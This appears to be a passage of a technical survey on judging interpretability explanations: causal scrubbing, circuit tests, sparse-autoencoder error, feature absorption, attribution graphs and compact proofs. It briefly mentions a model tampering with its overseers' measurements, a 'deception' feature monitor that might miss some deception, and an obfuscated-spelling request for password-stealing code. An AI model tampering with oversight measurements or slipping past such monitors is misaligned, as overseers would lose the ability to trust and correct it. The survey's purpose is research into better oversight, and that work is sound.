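An attention head uses a query that determines what it looks for, keys that determine what it finds at each earlier position, and values that it copies. The standard account includes a claim about where each of these comes from. Testing the claims one at a time recovered 90% for values, 79% for keys and 51% for queries, but testing them together recovered only 35%. The researchers then revised the hypothesis step by step.

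| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head on the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads as they are, with no simplification | 91% |
| Simplifies those heads again, treating three of them as if they looked only at the current token | 86% |
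| Adds a rule for places where the previous-token head looks elsewhere, such as after quotation marks | 89% |

The researchers replaced the version that scored 91% with one that scored 86%, because the first version left the activations of four heads unswapped and so explained nothing about those heads. A hypothesis that everything matters and nothing may be swapped would score 100%. The score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how specific the hypothesis is, which causal scrubbing doesn't provide.

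In the revised hypotheses, the interpretation graph was the model's own graph with some arrows removed, so the experiment tested which routes carry useful information, but not what that information means. The researchers say that their hypotheses were not fully specific or fully understandable to humans. The 89% here is not comparable with the 72% for the parentheses because the baselines differ.

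### Wrong explanations that pass

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small computations whose workings they knew. One of them adds four digits from left to right. They wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of the digits, and the scrubbed loss rose as the order moved further from the true one. Swapping the first two digits, which changes nothing important, left the loss at zero. So the method can rank explanations sensibly.

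Causal scrubbing can also fail to detect a false account of the mechanism. Scheurer and colleagues built a computation that takes two whole numbers from 1 to 9, computes the reciprocal of each and checks whether the first reciprocal is smaller. The hypothesis that it only checks whether the first number is larger gets a perfect score, because both procedures give the same answer on every input. Similarly, a hypothesis with a single node for "sorts the list" passes whichever sorting method the model uses. One of causal scrubbing's developers replied that a hypothesis that split one sorting method into its steps would fail on a model that uses another. That is right, but it means the test checks a mechanism only in as much detail as the hypothesis gives.

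A more serious problem is that errors can cancel in the average, so that a hypothesis passes even though it predicts the wrong outputs. Suppose that in the toy model with three digits, A checks whether the first number exceeds 5, while the right answer still depends on whether it exceeds 3. The model then wrongly outputs false when the first number is 4 or 5 and the second is 3 or less, which happens on 8% of inputs. If we test the false hypothesis that A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, the scrubbed model is also wrong on exactly 8% of inputs, so the hypothesis scores 100%.

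However, the errors are distributed differently. The original model always gets (5, 0, 4) wrong and always gets (8, 0, 4) right, while the scrubbed model gets each wrong just under 10% of the time. These changes cancel out in the total because the swaps spread the model's mistakes evenly over every input whose right answer is true. Scheurer and colleagues found that such cancellation mostly happens when the original model makes errors, and every large language model makes errors.

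The same weakness appears with the one-neuron network from earlier. Causal scrubbing lets a researcher rewrite the model in any form that gives identical outputs, so each output can become "a copy of the feature, plus an error". If the researcher then labels the error unimportant, the algorithm takes its value from random texts. The average loss is still 0.0002 and the explanation scores exactly 100%. But the errors now land on random texts instead of French texts about dogs, and the explanation doesn't identify which texts cause the failure. Redwood's researchers recommend this kind of rewriting for networks with superposition and consider the result correct, because the network does carry both features despite the interference. That is reasonable for explaining why the network usually works, but the errors set aside as noise may be what matters for a safety case.

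Comparing losses input by input would expose both examples, but it would also penalize explanations for noise, so the method's developers prefer averages. Another remedy is to let an adversary choose the swaps. In the toy example, the worst swaps allowed under the false hypothesis make the model wrong on 84% of inputs, while under the true hypothesis the error rate stays at 8%. Scheurer and colleagues agree that testing the worst case would catch their examples, but suspect it would be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

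The freedom to rewrite also allows empty explanations. A researcher could replace the whole model with a table that lists its output for every input in the dataset. If the model never makes a mistake, its loss is always zero, so the researcher could replace the entire loss calculation with zero. Either rewrite would pass the test without explaining how the model works. Redwood's researchers acknowledge this and say that the method checks whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it is mechanistic.

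### Only as good as the data

Every swap draws on the dataset, so the test covers only what the dataset contains. If a hypothesis treats all inputs with some property as equivalent, but only one input in the dataset has that property, the algorithm can swap that input only with itself. Correlated properties cause a similar problem. The first parentheses hypothesis left out the check on the opening parenthesis and still scored 88%, and the researchers could not tell from that score that anything was missing. They also tested only random strings, not the adversarial ones on which the model performs poorly.

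Like any other average, the average result of these swaps can easily miss rare behaviour. If a module acts only on a phrase that appears in one text in a million, a random swap almost always replaces one inactive value with another, so a hundred thousand swaps would probably not disprove an explanation in which the module is unimportant.

Passing therefore means that the swaps a hypothesis allows did not refute it, on average over this distribution of inputs. One of the developers regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses. He would rather describe it as a way to derive one strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then check. If the prediction fails, something is wrong with the hypothesis, but if it holds, the hypothesis may still be false. Redwood had also contrasted its method with mathematical proof, since later evidence can overturn an explanation that has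 passed.

The method can also require a lot of computation, because the algorithm follows every path back from the output separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If an interpretation has two nodes in each layer and each node feeds both nodes in the next, ten layers give about a thousand paths and forty give about a trillion. A developer confirmed the problem and said that Redwood had made several attempts to fix it.

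### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford developed a related approach, causal abstraction, in which swaps may change the output. In an interchange intervention, a researcher replaces an activation with its value on another input and makes the matching replacement in the interpretation. The outputs of the network and the interpretation should then change in the same way.

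The difference matters when properties occur together. Suppose that in every input of the toy dataset, the first two numbers either both exceed 3 or both don't. Then a hypothesis that D outputs true only when both numbers exceed 3 (an AND) gives the same answer as the OR on every input. Causal scrubbing never gives D one "yes" and one "no", so both hypotheses pass. In an interchange intervention, a researcher could run the model on (5, 6, 7) but replace A's activation with the one from (2, 1, 4). D then receives "no" from A and "yes" from B. The AND hypothesis predicts false, but the model outputs true, so the hypothesis fails.

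No input in that dataset produces this combination, though. When a developer of causal scrubbing considered adding swaps that should change the behaviour, he worried that they might push the model into states it never normally enters, where even a correct explanation could fail. That concern is fair if the goal is to learn how a model works on its usual data. For safety, it seems better to risk rejecting a correct explanation, because correlations in the test data may not hold once people use the system.

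A commenter who compared the Stanford and Redwood approaches in detail thought they shared the same basic idea. He noted that one Stanford paper measured the largest set of inputs on which a hypothesis holds perfectly, whereas Redwood takes an average. The Stanford measure wouldn't let errors cancel. The early Stanford work also made only one swap at a time, but later papers allow several. Causal abstraction also has trivial cases if the map between activations and interpreted values can be arbitrarily complicated.

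### Statistical tests of circuits

Neither approach sets a threshold for how close a match must be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces the percentage with pass-or-fail tests. These tests apply to circuits, so they check which connections produce the behavior and don't require an interpretation of what those connections carry.

The equivalence test runs the circuit and the full model on the same examples and counts how often each does better. If they are equivalent, each should do better on about half of them, within a set tolerance. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are statistically related to the full model's. If they are, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit. The minimality test adds random, presumably useless connections to the circuit and measures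 the effect of removing them. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing a random one.

They applied the tests to two circuits built into models by hand and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
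| Completing the documentation of a program | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a date with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the four circuits from trained models was equivalent to the model it came from. Shi and colleagues stress that these circuits are still far from random parts of the network. Two of the circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model, so those two also contained unnecessary connections.

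A pass is again weaker evidence than a failure. Each test assumes the circuit is ideal and fails it only if the data contradict this, so a circuit can pass because there were too few examples. The equivalence test also ignores how far the circuit's outputs are from the model's. In the earlier example, the model had logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit had 3 and 2. Each had the larger logit difference on one sentence, so the circuit would pass a test on many such pairs of sentences, even though it is off by 1 on every sentence.

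### What researchers have done with the method

Shlegeris considers causal scrubbing the most reasonable available measure of how much someone has explained, but thinks its main contribution was negative. It showed that induction heads are more complicated than many people had claimed, and it gave mediocre results when Redwood applied it to indirect object identification. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months later, partly because of these results.

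He suspects that few others took up the method because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad, and he thinks most of them are bad. A colleague replied that the method had seen some later use. The colleague had tested explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and found that they held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability puzzles. Causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, which automatically searches for the connections that matter to a behaviour but does not interpret the parts of the resulting circuit.

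All of these uses concern tiny networks or single behaviours. Nobody in that discussion knew of researchers who had written down an explanation of a whole language model and scrubbed it, and no such result appears to have been published since. Cost is one obstacle, but a more basic one is the lack of an explanation to test. Shlegeris wrote that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and that he didn't expect interpretability research to do so. He advised researchers who work with a model's internals to judge their methods by practical results instead, such as whether they can detect when a model has tampered with the measurements its overseers rely on.

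## The part of a network that explanations leave out

The tests described so far measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation captures. Some researchers have studied the remainder instead. For a sparse autoencoder it is easy to compute, because the autoencoder outputs a reconstruction of each activation and anyone can subtract that from the original:

activation = reconstruction + error

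Suppose a network's activation on a French text about lichens has two parts at right angles to each other, one of size 10 that represents French and one of size 1 that represents lichens. An autoencoder has a French feature, which it sets to 9 instead of 10, and no lichen feature. Its error then has a part of size 1 in each direction. The French part is a flaw in the autoencoder that rescaling would fix, while the lichen part is something the network represents and the autoencoder leaves out.

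The error is 2 out of 101 in squared length, so the autoencoder accounts for 98% of this activation, but it loses all the information about the lichens.

Errors may also come from structure that an autoencoder is poorly suited to represent. An autoencoder represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, called its dictionary. Random noise spread over all the dimensions doesn't fit this form, and neither would a feature that the network represents by something other than a direction. Gao and colleagues suspected such structure because the error of their autoencoders fell towards a value above zero as the dictionaries grew.

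In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as a sum of three parts: features missing from the autoencoder's dictionary, dense structure that no short list of directions can capture, and mistakes the autoencoder introduces. A larger dictionary directly addresses only the missing features.

### Features too rare to find

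Researchers often call the unexplained part "dark matter", a comparison Chris Olah made in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). An autoencoder with 13 million working features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each of them rarer. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that picks out the brightest stars first, and thought most features might stay out of reach. Later writers use "dark matter" more loosely, for everything in an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

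Autoencoders miss rare features because training minimises the average error, and missing a feature that is active on one token in a million barely raises that average. A dictionary of limited size therefore fills up with common features.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* measured how rare a concept can be before a dictionary is likely to lack a feature for it, using three dictionaries trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many features in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

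| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Working features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

The researchers took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked which had a feature. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it and took the five most active features. They then had Claude describe what each feature responds to, and asked a person whether any description specifically picked out the concept.

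The result was close to a simple rule. A concept has an even chance of its own feature when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, that means a concept mentioned about once in 12 million tokens. The same rule held for all three dictionaries and roughly for all four categories. By this reckoning, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. (Some of the "dead" features may only be rare. A feature active once in 12 million tokens has a better than 40% chance of staying silent through a sample of 10 million.)

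Even the largest dictionary leaves out things the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

A concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of other features. The researchers point out that one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City, so the reconstruction could be accurate without a New York City feature. That improves loss recovered, but it doesn't help someone checking a list of features for a dangerous one, because the dangerous concept might be present only as a combination that nobody thought to look for.

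### How much of the error is predictable

An autoencoder is a fixed function, so the activation completely determines the error. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error from the activation with the simplest kind of rule, a linear one. They used published autoencoders for three language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. After dropping the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, they had about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 of these to find the matrix that best predicts the error, and tested it on the rest.

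The matrix predicted about half of the error's variance. The share ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for larger dictionaries and for autoencoders that use more features per token. Predicting only the size of the error was easier. The headline figure is over 90% of the variance, but most individual results fall between 70% and 95%, with weaker results in the first and last few layers.

The lichen example shows why such predictions point to missing features. If the autoencoder always sets French 10% too low, a matrix that keeps the whole lichen part of the activation and a tenth of the French part gives the exact error. A linear formula also gives the squared length, by multiplying the French part by 10 and the lichen part by 1, then adding the results. For a French text about lichens, this correctly gives 100 + 1 = 101, and the formula also works when either feature is absent. It works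 because the two features are at right angles and each has a fixed strength when present. Real features meet these conditions only approximately, but if a linear rule predicts the size of an error well, the error is probably made up largely of features.

The matrix does not seem to have been only correcting features set too low, like French in the example. Engels and colleagues did find that reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, as they would be if features were set too low. But if that were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the similarity was about 0.5.

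They also compared autoencoders of different sizes on the same tokens in Gemma 2 9B. Multiplying a small autoencoder's error on each token by one constant predicted a larger one's error well, although the prediction got worse as the difference in size grew. Larger autoencoders therefore mostly do badly on the same contexts as smaller ones. Researchers can use this to forecast a large autoencoder's results before training it, but it is discouraging for anyone who hoped that more features would fix the hard cases.

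### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the matrix predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". In a middle layer of each Gemma model, they compared dictionaries of different sizes while keeping the number of active features per token about the same. The nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation, so almost all the improvement from larger dictionaries came from reducing the linear error. In other layers, the nonlinear error shrank a little. If the middle-layer trend continues, even an enormous dictionary would leave all of the nonlinear error and some of the linear error.

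They propose that linear error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, while nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes introduced by the autoencoder. To test this, they needed activations whose true features they knew, so they used an autoencoder's reconstructions as the activations. They then added random noise to the activations to imitate dense structure, or to the autoencoder's output to imitate introduced mistakes. Their estimate of each kind of error closely followed the matching kind of noise, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. However, the method did not work on sums of random vectors, so it seems to depend on how real features are arranged.

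They also trained a new autoencoder on each kind of error. The one trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. The features from the nonlinear error were about five percentage points less interpretable, as scored by a language model. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small for two kinds of error that are supposed to have different origins. They measured the split between the two kinds, but the explanation of what causes each is still a hypothesis.

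Nonlinear error worsens the model's predictions even if it is only an artefact of the autoencoder. When Engels and colleagues added each kind of error back to the reconstruction, it recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, though linear error may have recovered slightly more. This complicates the use of loss recovered as a measure of understanding, because some of the missing percentage may reflect flaws in the autoencoder rather than gaps in what researchers know about the network.

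### Errors compared with random changes

Wes Gurnee had earlier compared autoencoder errors with random errors in GPT-2 small. He replaced each residual-stream activation either with its reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one token, so it didn't come from errors building up over many tokens. Many reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as a random point did, while many others changed them far more.

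Gurnee called these errors pathological, but Engels and colleagues cite two later studies that used a different baseline. These studies moved the activation along the difference between two real activations, rather than in a completely random direction, and found that this did as much harm as the reconstruction.

A likely reason is that a random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions has little to do with anything the later layers respond to, while the difference between two real activations consists of things the network represents. On this reading, the errors are only about as harmful as changes to meaningful content, but that is still a reason not to dismiss them as noise.

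Experiments on subject–verb agreement suggest more specifically what an error can contain. In the circuits that Marks and colleagues built, removing the errors in the residual stream badly damaged the model. In a follow-up on Gemma 2 2B, researchers removed the errors at the last token before the verb in all but the last two layers, and the circuit score fell to 0.13. When they then restored about 25 autoencoder features in two of the later layers to their normal values, the score rose to around 0.8.

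Much of the errors' effect therefore appears to pass through features that later dictionaries do list. The errors might contain intermediate steps in computing those features, or features that the earlier dictionaries missed. A less interesting possibility is that removing the errors pushed the later layers outside their normal range. The researchers described their results as preliminary and could not determine which explanation was right.

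### Gaps that leave no error

An autoencoder can also have a wrong dictionary and no reconstruction error. Suppose every text about dogs activates an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction, each with size 1 and at right angles. The natural dictionary would represent these texts with an animal feature and a dog feature. But training penalises the total strength of active features. Those two features have a total strength of 2, whereas a single feature pointing halfway between the two directions needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the penalty pushes training towards the single feature. The animal feature is then active for cats and horses but not for dogs.

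An autoencoder feature can seem to have one clear meaning but fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific feature activates instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for US cities that leaves out New York and Los Angeles. *A is for Absorption* calls this problem feature absorption and found it in hundreds of autoencoders trained on language models. The paper traces it to the sparsity penalty, which absorption reduces whenever some features are special cases of others. Its results suggest that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity is not enough to prevent absorption.

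For safety, absorption may be worse than an ordinary reconstruction error, because it doesn't show up in the residual. Someone could monitor a feature labelled "deception", see that it activates only on deception, and not know that it fails to activate on one common kind of deception.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

A circuit built from features needs some way to represent what the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the outputs of a model's MLP layers from those layers' inputs. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had 30 million features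 and an error of 21.7%.

When the transcoder replaced every MLP layer in the research model, the altered model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was deliberately demanding, since it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the transcoder's errors and keep the attention patterns fixed. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. They draw its computation as an attribution graph, with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and weighted arrows for the effect of one node on another. Each correction appears as an error node. It affects later nodes but has no arrows leading into it, so the graph doesn't show where its contribution came from or what it means.

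Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score measures the share of each node's input that comes from somewhere other than an error node, giving more weight to influential nodes. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

Suppose an output depends on a chain of three steps, and at each step 80% of the input comes from the previous step and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, because just 51% of the influence traces back to the prompt. In one of Anthropic's example graphs, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. A graph for the same prompt, built with a separate transcoder for each layer, had similar completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of 0.37. Cross-layer features probably help because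 they shorten the chains, leaving fewer places for errors to enter.

These scores are for a single prompt, and people rarely read the whole graph. Graphs are pruned to make them easier to read, and everything removed counts as error. For another prompt, completeness was 0.87 with the graph cut to 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting), and 0.58 with 27.

Neither score covers attention, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues tried a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". The graph correctly shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It does not show why the model attended to that word, which researchers could already explain with induction heads. A graph can therefore have few error nodes and still omit the main step.

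Error nodes can also dominate part of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This did not surprise them, because the transcoder had seen little text like this in training. But people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write unusual prompts, so the residual may be largest where a safety researcher most needs an explanation.

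### Attempts to shrink the residual

The most direct remedy is a larger dictionary, but the compute needed to train an autoencoder rises quickly with its size. Compute is proportional to the number of features times the amount of training data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* assumes, in a rough estimate, that an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it. If so, the data needed also grows in proportion to the number of features, and compute grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million working features to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute, even if none of the new features were dead.

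Larger dictionaries also split features that people might prefer to keep whole. One "San Francisco" feature in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features became less general as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder would have had broader features but captured less of the computation, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

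Engels and colleagues tried to explain more of the network's activity with existing dictionaries. In one experiment, they kept the dictionary fixed but used a slower, more careful method to choose which features to activate for each token. This cut the unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. In another, they used features from the preceding attention and MLP layers to predict the error. These features predicted up to about 10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues suggest that future autoencoders might need a separate channel for dense structure or a penalty other than sparsity.

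Since 2025, other researchers have tried to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. They look for simple components that add up to the original weights, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. If the components do add up, they leave out nothing in the weights. Researchers still have to show that the few components selected for an input are enough to produce the network's behaviour, and then work out what each one does.

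The first methods of this kind required a lot of computation and were sensitive to their settings. A method from later in 2025 requires less. It trains a second network to predict which components are needed for a given input, then ablates the others by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. The approach resembles causal scrubbing. The early demonstrations used small networks, and the researchers already knew the mechanisms in most of them.

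In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried training models that would be easier to explain. They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. On simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

A weight-sparse model has so few connections that it needs much more compute to match an ordinary model's performance. Explaining such a model also doesn't explain the models people already use, unless someone can show that the two work in the same way. And the OpenAI researchers tested their circuits with mean ablation, so the score still depends on what that baseline preserves. Weight-sparse training seems the most promising of these approaches for anyone free to choose which model to deploy, but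 that freedom helps little if the explainable model is far less capable than its competitors.

### Why a small error can have a large effect

Suppose a neuron in a later layer multiplies the lichen part of the activation by 20, subtracts 10, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. On the French text about lichens, the lichen part is 1, so the neuron outputs 10. If we replace the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the lichen part is 0 and the neuron outputs 0. The missing lichen feature accounted for only 1% of the activation's squared length, but it determined whether the neuron was active.

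The network's weights determine how much each direction matters, and training can give a large weight to a small signal. Researchers can therefore use an error's size to limit its possible effect only if they also know how much the rest of the network could amplify it. If each of 40 later layers could multiply a change by at most 1.5, the total amplification could in principle reach about 11 million times. Real errors rarely come near this limit, because the directions that one layer amplifies most are seldom the ones that the next layer amplifies most. But a researcher who knows only the size of an error cannot rule out such amplification, and a proof that treats the residual as noise has to allow for the worst direction the noise could take.

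## Turning an explanation into a proof about the model

Proof is a stricter standard than loss recovered or causal scrubbing because it has to allow for the worst case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that someone who understands why a network gives the right answers should be able to prove that it does without trying every input.

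In one method, researchers write a program that computes a number from a network's weights, and prove on paper that this number can never exceed the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. The explanation guides the design of the program, but the proof doesn't assume that the explanation is true. A bad explanation therefore leads to a low number, but can't make it exceed the network's accuracy. Causal scrubbing lacks this protection, because errors can cancel and a false hypothesis can score 100%.

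The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program does. At one extreme, the program runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes extremely long. At the other, it checks no inputs and reports that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. A researcher who doesn't understand the network can still get a result between these extremes by checking only some inputs. For a network that is always right, checking half of them proves an accuracy of at least 50%. By this standard, an explanation is good if it gives a higher bound for the same amount of computation.

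### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on Max-of-K, a task in which small transformers read K numbers and output the largest. In the main experiment, K was four and the numbers ranged from 0 to 63, which allows about 16.8 million inputs, few enough to check them all. The transformers had one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and they were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

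The attention head gives each number a weight that depends almost entirely on its size. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, and the model answers with whichever number gets the highest score. If the input is 30, 12, 5 and 20, nearly all the weight goes to 30. If it is 30, 29, 29 and 29, 30 gets only about 53% of the weight, but that is still enough for the model to answer 30 if the copying is reliable. The copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in roughly one input in 7,000.

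The output also depends slightly on the order of the numbers and on a direct path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the head. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of order on attention, the average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. By the standards of an ablation test, the explanation is nearly complete.

Gross and colleagues' first proof that avoids checking every input uses only part of the explanation. It relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what it copies from each number. From this they prove a result for one-layer transformers without MLPs. Suppose the model is right whenever the largest number is 50, the last is 30 and the others include only one further value, either 10 or 20. Then it is also right when 10 and 20 appear together, as in the input 50, 10, 20, 30. The program therefore only has to consider inputs with at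 most three different numbers, the largest, the last and one other, and it assumes the least favourable order. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however many numbers the model reads.

This "cubic" proof needs about four million times less computation than checking every input, and it guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that the step requires surprisingly little insight. It is enough to know that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token and to treat everything else as error.

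### What a shorter proof costs

To run in less than cubic time, the program can't go through every combination of three numbers, so it has to use more of the explanation. Since small numbers get little attention, the program can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume that the input contains whichever of them would hurt the model's answer most. The bounds below are averages over 151 models trained from different random seeds.

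| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Consider at most three different numbers (cubic) | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group them, but combine worst cases naively | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group them, and avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% |

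The gap between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from one rearrangement of terms. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rivals is the sum of two contributions, and both depend on the largest number. For one value of that number they are 10 and 0, and for another they are 0 and 10, so the lead is always 10. A program that finds the worst case of each contribution separately gets 0 + 0, so it can't guarantee any lead. If it first moves the part of the second contribution that depends on the largest number into the first, it gets 10. A researcher who knows what each part of the network varies with can tell where to rearrange terms like this.

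Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: the exhaustive one, the cubic one and 100 variants of the shorter kind. They also tested the approach on another 604 models, covering four values of K. To measure how much understanding a proof used, they counted the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure held. The count was about a billion for the exhaustive proof, 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shorter ones. Shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. Among shorter proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models whose attention fitted the simplified account better, although in the clearest case this explained only about 40% of the variation.

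*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability methods by the virtues a good explanation should have, points out that compact proofs optimise directly for accuracy and simplicity. Loss recovered measures only accuracy. The hypothesis that everything matters therefore scores 100% under causal scrubbing, but as the basis for a compact proof it leads to the exhaustive proof, whose length shows that the hypothesis isn't simple.

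The result is less impressive as a guarantee. An accuracy bound of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, while the average model is actually wrong on about 13,000. Gross and colleagues also admit that they could not much shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and that they learned nothing qualitatively new about the model from the proofs.

### Small errors that might all add up

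Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation". It sets the unexplained parts of the network to whatever values would hurt performance most, rather than to zeros, averages or values from another input. An adversary could similarly choose the worst swaps in causal scrubbing.

The attention matrix in the Max-of-K models shows how much this can weaken a guarantee. One pattern in the matrix, the preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the network stores only the matrices whose product is the attention matrix, and multiplying them out takes more computation than the shortest proofs allow. Gross and colleagues therefore tried to simplify each stored matrix separately. The remainders were small and looked random, but their worst possible combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than their actual one, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.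 They call this problem compounding structureless noise.

A simple calculation shows why the worst-case error bound grows so quickly. Suppose each layer computes each value by adding up 100 values from the previous layer, each multiplied by either +0.1 or −0.1, and each of those values has an error of about 1. If the signs follow no pattern, most of the errors cancel and the new error is also about 1, because 0.1 × √100 = 1. Someone who hasn't examined the signs has to allow for all 100 errors pushing the same way, which gives an error of 10. After four such layers, the typical error is still about 1, but the worst-case bound is 10,000. If the right answer normally leads by 20, the network is almost always right, but a proof that relies on this bound can't establish that for any input.

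Examining the signs would solve the problem in this example, since anyone can multiply four matrices together. This is much harder when the network applies a function such as ReLU between the matrices. Gross told Filan that one then has to consider all the ways these functions might interact, which in effect means running the network on every input again. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases such errors just happen not to build up, for no short, readable reason.

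### Clock arithmetic and permutations

Two follow-up projects tried the method on networks with MLPs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but they treated the MLP as a black box and confirmed what it did by trying every input.

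Yip and colleagues worked out how it does it. Before the MLP, the network has an angle halfway between those of the two inputs, a and b. The MLP has to double this angle to get the angle of their sum. Each of its 512 neurons responds most strongly to one particular angle and pushes the output towards twice that angle. Adding up the neurons approximates the area under a curve with a row of rectangles, one rectangle per neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the total for a candidate answer c would be

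⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where k sets how fast the angle turns as the numbers increase. This is largest when c is the right answer.

The number and widths of the rectangles limit how far their sum can be from the true area, so Yip and colleagues could bound the MLP's error without running it on every input. In the model they studied most closely, they proved that the error was at most 48–70% of the quantity the MLP computes, depending on the frequency k. The actual error was 3–5%. Here too, errors partly cancel, because too much area in one place makes up for too little next to it, but they didn't know how to include this in the proof without a lot of computation. The bound also covers only the MLP's calculation, not the accuracy of the whole model.

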